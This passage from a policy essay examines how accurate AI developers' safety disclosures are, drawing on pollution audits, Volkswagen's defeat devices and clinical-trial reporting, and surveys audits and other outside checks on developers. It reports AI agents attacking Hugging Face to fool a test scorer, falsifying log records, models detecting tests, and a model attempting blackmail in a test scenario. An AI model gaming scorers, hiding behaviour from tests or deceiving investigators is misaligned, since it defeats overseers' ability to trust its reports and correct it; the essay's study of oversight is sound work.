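Disclosing failures can also be good publicity. Anthropic's 3.1% looks like an achievement beside the 21% it reported for the previous version. A frightening cyber result makes a model look powerful, and researchers may prefer to work for a company that publishes awkward findings. Disclosures with no such benefit deserve the most credit, such as OpenAI's admission about its monitoring, which outsiders then used to accuse it of breaking SB 53.

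A more sceptical reading is that developers are frank about failures that don't change what they do. A company can report that a model misbehaved in 3.1% of scenarios and release it the same day. Admitting that the model had crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards would have far greater consequences, and on that question the cards rely on judgments that outsiders can't easily test. Developers do sometimes make such admissions, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber risk, but outsiders can't tell how many are missing.

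The law probably did not create this candour. In May 2025, seven months before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one version of an invented scenario. The finding made headlines around the world, and Anthropic continued to publish similar results. So far, the penalties do not appear to have caused or stopped detailed reporting of failures.

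That could change now that California has sued OpenAI and used the company's own incident disclosures in its complaint. If OpenAI behaves like the companies that Rogers and Van Buskirk studied, its next cards will contain fewer numbers, wider ranges and fewer statements about internal agents. But OpenAI has at least one reason not to cut back, because the complaint also accuses it of telling the public too little. Its competitors will read the same complaint. If developers in general published fewer figures such as the 3.1%, that would be the first good evidence that legal risk was making safety documents worse.

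## How accurate required self-reports are with and without outside checks

Researchers who study company forecasts can rarely find out what managers knew when they wrote them. Pollution reports are easier to check because someone can measure a factory's pollution again. Several governments require polluters to report their own pollution or pay someone else to report it, and can punish those who break the rules. In a few cases, later measurements showed how accurate the reports were.

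A company can break a reporting law by filing nothing or by filing a false report. Anyone with a list of who must report can spot a missing report, but spotting a false one requires evidence from outside the report.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audits of industrial plants in 2009 and 2010. The sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories.

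From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. The regulator did use its powers against polluters, and in the year before the experiment it cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants at least once.

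But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers left 240 plants under this system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, and had engineering colleges re-measure a random 20% of their readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

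Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in both groups. They tested for the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same technology.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
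| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal fell by about 80%. The old system was even worse for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the plants put 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges put 59% over it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the auditors placed 73% there, presumably because a barely legal reading attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

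Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately, but they did find two clues. When accuracy began to affect pay, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges re-measured one of their readings there, perhaps because they realised they might be checked again. The legal penalties were the same for both groups, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and the greater chance of detection.

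Penalties still affected how much the plants polluted afterward. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when its own readings were over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they were under 1.5 times the limit.

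The new system made reports much more accurate but had no clear effect on how many plants filed them. In both years, roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit, and the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. They put the cost at around $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

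### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government set local governments targets for cutting air pollution and rewarded them for success, but let them report their own results, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). China began to introduce automatic monitoring in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

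Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared air-quality readings from just before and just after monitors were automated. Automating a monitor doesn't change the air, so a sudden change in the figures probably reflects a change in reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings are correct, a city with a true level of 135 had been reporting 100, which is about 26% too low.

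Some of that difference could be due to poor equipment instead of dishonesty. In a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Poorer cities may have had worse instruments, but officials in dirtier cities had more reason to underreport.

A new national penalty is unlikely to explain the jump, because cities automated on different dates. The jump happened because officials lost control of the readings.

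Automation also led people to search online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests that many residents had believed the old figures. Unlike the readers in Kartik's theory, they apparently didn't correct for the exaggeration, and some probably went without protection they would otherwise have bought.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Reports can also be inaccurate because companies calculate the figures instead of measuring them. American factories must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory and can fine companies that break the reporting rules. But as the National Academies explain, a factory may calculate its releases by subtracting the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought.

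A company can be badly wrong about its pollution without lying. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 tonnes of a solvent, calculates that 990 tonnes left in its products, and reports a release of 10 tonnes. If its purchase records are off by up to 1%, the true release could be anything from zero to 20 tonnes.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentrations. Monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources, so this is weaker evidence of false reporting than a second measurement at the same chimney would be. The comparison didn't involve a change in penalties or checks, so it can't show what would have made the reports more accurate.

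The EPA's own checks are fairly light. The EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes calls to facilities that report the largest releases or the biggest changes from the previous year, and to some that report suspiciously low releases. These calls can catch errors such as a misplaced decimal point, but a plausible false figure that changes little from year to year would probably not prompt a call.

Some reporting errors make a company look worse than it is. Public data on the EPA's website showed an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland. When a reporter for the news organisation ProPublica went to investigate, the hot spot turned out not to exist. The figures had gone uncorrected even though they were public.

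### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen deceived regulators even though they ran their own tests. Carmakers must certify that the cars they sell in the United States meet emissions standards, and must test some cars after production. The EPA tests a few dozen more cars each year. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels detected official tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

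Even a very large penalty does little to deter a company that thinks it will never be caught. Volkswagen faced Clean Air Act penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or roughly $18 billion for the nearly half a million cars involved in the United States. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that Honda and Ford had already paid $267 million and $7.8 million in 1998 to settle accusations that they had used defeat devices, and that the EPA had accused Volkswagen itself of using them in 1973.

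Neither the manufacturer's follow-up tests nor the EPA's own revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it, though they weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had paid them to test cars sold in America because it wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. According to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), they tested three cars in a laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013.

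One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard on the road by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, met its targets, so clean diesel was at least possible.

Outside researchers reported the discrepancy in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall that December. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a press release from California's air regulator, CARB, the company admitted the deception in September 2015, after EPA and CARB had demanded an explanation. It took regulators with power over Volkswagen's sales to get the admission.

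Europe relied more on government testing before sale, and also missed Volkswagen's cheating. An outside check doesn't help much if the product can detect it, and Needham and colleagues found that AI models can often detect tests too. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending or noticing it. The developer could then publish an honest report that is wrong. The closest equivalent of a road test would be examining what the model does in ordinary use, which usually requires access to the developer's logs.

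Volkswagen is a single famous case, so it can't show how many other manufacturers the penalties deterred.

### Clinical trials with missing results

The main problem with reporting under American clinical trial law is missing reports. The organisation that runs a trial must generally post its results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine it more than $10,000 for each day it is late.

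DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify whose results were due under the rules by September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. They estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that it had ever imposed one. The FDA told them it preferred to achieve voluntary compliance.

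The deadline still seems to have had some effect, because many more results arrived as it approached. Companies were considerably more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial organisations. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

DeVito and colleagues did not check whether the results were accurate, but they cite earlier research that found the results on the website were generally of high quality and often more complete than those in medical journals. If that is right, the main problem was failure to report results, whereas in Gujarat it was false reports.

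The FDA has become more active in 2026. It calculated that 29.6% of trials covered by the rules lacked results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. That is lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial. On 30 March, the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. These were not formal notices of noncompliance (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*). The agency did send noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). It is unclear whether it has fined anybody since 2019.

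Organisations must register their clinical trials as well as report the results, so outsiders can see which results are missing. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute uses the register to name trials with overdue results in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, since the FDA does not publish its own tracker. AI developers have no such register of their evaluations. If a developer filed a list of planned tests before running them, outsiders could see which results were missing, as they can with drug trials.

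The FDA has also tried a cheaper way to discourage false statements. In July 2025, it began publishing its letters explaining why it rejected a drug. Analysts told BioSpace that companies have since become more forthcoming about these decisions, because the agency's letter would contradict a misleading account. This is only the analysts' impression, but it suggests that the European Commission loses a deterrent to misleading statements by keeping most of what AI developers tell it confidential.

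### How far the comparison with AI holds

Re-measurement worked in Gujarat because everyone agreed on what to measure. The dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent laboratories with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. No such unit exists for how much a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The chemists who rated such help for Anthropic's September card disagreed widely, so a developer could report the lowest rating and an inspector the higher ones without either of them lying.

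Even a numerical score can vary a lot between honest testers because they use different prompts and tools. Suppose these differences give scores for the same model a standard deviation of 0.10, and a developer reports 0.70 while an inspector gets 0.80. The difference between two honest scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the inspector's score would be at least 0.10 higher about 24% of the time by chance. Pollution readings vary too, but Duflo and colleagues could average over more than a thousand pairs of them. An AI inspector would have far fewer tests to compare.

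An AI inspector can also make the same mistake as the developer. If both use weak prompts, they will agree on a score that is too low, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Safeguards are even harder to measure because attackers change their methods, so a safeguard that stopped every attack in one test might not stop later ones.

Some statements in system cards are much closer to pollution readings. An inspector could compare a list of all internal agents with the list of monitored ones, or count the failures in 1,800 recorded scenarios. An inspector could also use a random sample to check Anthropic's claim of misbehaviour in "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored completions. If 30,000 randomly chosen completions contained no case, the inspector could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. But the inspector would first need access to the logs.

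More accurate reports might also change developers' behaviour less than they changed the Gujarat plants'. Those plants knew that the regulator punished the worst polluters. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but does not limit how risky a model may be. A developer that truthfully reports a dangerous model may therefore have broken no rule, though it may face pressure from customers and the press.

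These studies can't show how often AI developers misreport, because researchers tend to look for false reports where they already suspect them. Everyone involved in Gujarat's audits, for example, considered them unreliable before the experiment began. The Gujarat case is more useful as a warning, because its audits were considered unreliable even though they were compulsory, the auditors were qualified and the penalties were harsh. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, and the value of those audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone checks their work.

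## Who can check an AI developer's statements

A penalty for false statements works only if someone can detect them, and SB 53 gives outsiders few ways to check what developers say. Large developers must report how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required independent audits, and legislators later cut a similar requirement from SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, predicted in February 2026 that an audit requirement could return under California's next governor.

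The duty to report outside involvement still has some value, because a named evaluator is a potential witness. If a developer falsely claimed that METR had confirmed its findings, METR could deny it. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards often omit the methods, and that some mention outside evaluators without naming them. Readers of those cards can't ask the evaluators whether the developer summarised their work fairly.

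### What each kind of checker can see

| Checker | Access | Who pays | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The model, usually as customers see it | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | Often the developer, by contract |
| Reviewers of internal evidence | Records the developer supplies | The developer or the reviewer's own funders | Often the developer, through redactions |
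| Government institutes | The model, sometimes with internal documents | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| European Commission | The model and, if needed, its source code | Taxpayers | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs show them | The employee, who risks the job | Mostly the authorities |
| Prosecutors with subpoenas | Records they know to ask for | The state and the developer | The state, mainly by suing |
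| Victims of an incident | Their own systems | The victim | The victim |

Most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues. With that access, they can check whether a model refuses certain requests, but they can't check a figure taken from the developer's internal logs. The developer may also change the model soon after the test, and few evaluators get to repeat their tests. An evaluator that depends on the developer for early access has some reason to soften its criticism, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

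The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. A few developers have tried giving government institutes more material, such as internal documents and the model's written reasoning. Public funding makes the institutes less dependent on developers, but participation is voluntary, so a developer unhappy with an institute's findings could offer less access the next year. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists.

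Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

This power is suited to checking claims about what a model can do. If a system card reported a low virology score, the Commission's experts could rerun the test with better prompts. But testing the model wouldn't show how often it had misbehaved inside the company, so they would have to request the logs.

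Reviewers who see internal evidence can check whether it supports the developer's conclusion. METR did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. A competitor has the expertise and a motive to find faults, though it may hold back if it expects the same treatment in return. In all these arrangements, the reviewer mostly has to trust the developer to hand over the relevant records.

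### Employees, subpoenas and victims

An employee can reveal what the company knew when it published a statement, which nobody can learn by testing the model. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, including a false statement. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred, and can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If the employee later sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

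In the text that AGORA reproduces, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests whether models will help with weapons clearly qualifies. The definition might not cover an engineer who maintains the list of internal agents and notices that 300 of them are unmonitored, or a communications manager who is told by an executive to cut a bad result from a system card. It doesn't mention contractors.

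Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code still protects other employees who report suspected violations of any law to the government or a superior. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so section 1102.5 probably protects the engineer and the manager if they report one. But large developers don't have to offer them the anonymous internal channel that covered employees get, and SB 53 doesn't protect them for warning of a grave danger when nobody has broken a law.

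SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers doesn't apply to telling a journalist, and reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of these reports with anonymised totals. A whistleblower may therefore start an investigation without readers of the system card knowing about it.

Prosecutors can subpoena records that a company would not volunteer, but they first need a reason to investigate and some idea of what to request. Even then, the company may hand over little, as California says OpenAI did.

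Victims of an AI incident can disclose it without anyone's permission. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An internal OpenAI tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Without the alert, Hugging Face's announcement might not have led OpenAI to its agents so soon. But once Hugging Face had announced the attack, it would have been hard to keep quiet.

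Hugging Face published a detailed account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's report, with code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI had no control over that evidence. But a victim sees only the damage done to it, and an overoptimistic assessment of weapons risk has no victim until a disaster occurs.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine its agents' behaviour in the attack. Their investigation is the most informative outside check of 2026 so far, partly because METR and Redwood were open about its limits.

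Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe spending six days on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and they value that use at about $400,000. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

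The original plan was for a two-day investigation. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later used a simple search for agents that had used the board to add 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report significantly. A report based on only the two planned days would have had the same investigators' names on it but been much less reliable.

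They also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, so the test can't rule out that the company withheld something from both the board and the transcripts, but it would have exposed a crude attempt to hand over only the harmless transcripts.

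The investigators' findings broadly supported OpenAI's account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The investigators found that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators corrected the press more than they corrected OpenAI. They found that the agents could already produce the answers to the cybersecurity test and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators also described the agents' instructions, which Forlini criticised OpenAI's report for leaving out. The agents were told to solve each task only in the intended way.

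The investigation barely addresses the accusations in California's lawsuit. It didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their task didn't include checking its claims, so they could neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's assurances about monitoring. OpenAI's report is more useful there, because in it the company conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

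OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, and the investigators changed some of their emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. To protect themselves, they stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out. One of those redactions concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model.

The investigators could not run the internal model, and their task did not include explaining how its behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigators of such incidents need to run every model involved and search the training data.

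Any auditor of AI agents will face some of the investigators' difficulties. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they show that a company's logs can be wrong even if no employee has altered them. Because three people couldn't read so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

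### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should state how much confidence each audit can support. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels" and give very uncertain estimates of their cost.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
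| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, sloppy practice in the areas sampled | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

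If a developer publishes the results of eight tests it passed and leaves out a ninth it failed, an auditor at the first level would probably miss the omission, because that auditor reads what the developer supplies. An auditor at the second level samples the testing logs and interviews staff from several departments, and so has a fair chance of finding the failed test unless people are actively hiding it.

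The first level was already possible in January 2026, when the proposal appeared. Its contributors expected the second to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it, and thought the third and fourth might follow in 2027. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call such a system urgent, but some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain work from it.

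The OpenAI investigation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it was shorter than a typical first-level audit, but the investigators saw raw records that such an audit wouldn't normally include.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. The July attack supports their argument. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI sold, would have missed the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

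### The audits now on the way

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later. The auditor must check compliance with section 10 of the act, which includes the ban on false or misleading statements. On a plain reading, an auditor with access to the developer's records will have to consider every year whether the developer has misled the public. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

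The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Auditors must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. But overall they judge only whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a developer can pass despite smaller falsehoods. An auditor can also certify that a company has followed its framework even if the framework commits the company to very little.

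Skipping an audit carries the same penalties as making a false statement. A developer that refused its first audit would therefore risk a penalty of at most $1 million, about as much as a second-level audit costs.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers hold a trial audit before the duty begins. The act doesn't require anyone to publish the results of a trial audit, so a company could use one to correct its documents quietly. Later documents would be more accurate, but readers might never learn what was wrong with the earlier ones.

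California is regulating auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation that, for example, misrepresents something in an audit report. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to use one of these organisations. They must report each year on their methods and finances, but the law doesn't require them to report what they found at any company.

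The definition of an audit also became narrower. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version covered audits of whether a model complies with state law, and assessments against an advanced safety standard. The final law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs in order to comply, so testing how much a model helps with biological weapons may not count.

AB 1405, a companion law, creates a public registry of auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering covered audits in California. From 2029, auditors must meet independence rules and keep their records for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. Those records might show whether a published figure was right, even if the developer had deleted its own logs.

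The most ambitious promise is a voluntary one to embed third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could notice things that a visitor wouldn't, as the repeated visits to OpenAI suggest, but they might also come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they can choose which records to open and whether they can publish criticism without the developer's permission.

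The law could make these pledges partly enforceable. A large developer that commits to embedded evaluators in its SB 53 framework can be penalised for not having them. If it tells the public that the evaluators have full access when they don't, it has probably made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Payment, secrecy, cost and standards

Illinois developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did when many of their pollution readings turned out to be false. The act forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor will still know that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Because there are only a handful of large developers, losing one client could badly hurt a specialist firm. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings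 about auditors that depend on a few big clients.

Their remedies include standard contract terms, so that companies can't choose an auditor for its leniency, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. At the third level, they want someone other than the developer to pay. METR already refuses payment for this kind of assessment, but philanthropic money may not cover every developer every year. Illinois could come closer to the Gujarat reform, because it will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. If legislators extended those fees to audits, the state could assign and pay the auditors.

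Developers fear leaks of valuable or dangerous information, so Illinois lets them restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on site. Readers worry that a developer will redact criticism from an auditor's report. The Illinois act doesn't clearly entitle even the Attorney General to an unredacted report. Its public-records clause does mention unredacted reports in the state's possession, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

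The investigators at OpenAI found an easy partial solution, which is to require every auditor to state publicly whether the redactions hide anything important. Readers would then know when to be suspicious without learning any secrets. Illinois requires the auditor to explain its methods and conflicts of interest, but not to comment on the redactions.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size, and a shortage of competent auditors may be harder to solve. For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue and a $5 million audit 1%, before counting the time of the developer's own staff. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 with the backing of AI companies. Their support suggests they don't expect the expense to be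 ruinous.

The lack of standards is a more serious problem. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those come from professions that have debated their methods for a century, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for assessing AI as nascent. An auditor who can't say what counts as adequate testing may only confirm that each required document exists. California's criteria might help, but they are due on the same day Illinois's audits begin. In the meantime, auditors could concentrate on claims they can check against records.

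A lenient audit could protect a developer that has misled people. SB 53 exempts honest and reasonable statements, so a company accused of making a false statement would likely offer its clean audit report as evidence. Under SB 813, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive in lawsuits over harm from AI. A court hearing an SB 53 case would do well to treat audits the same way, and to ask whether the auditor saw the records behind the disputed statement.
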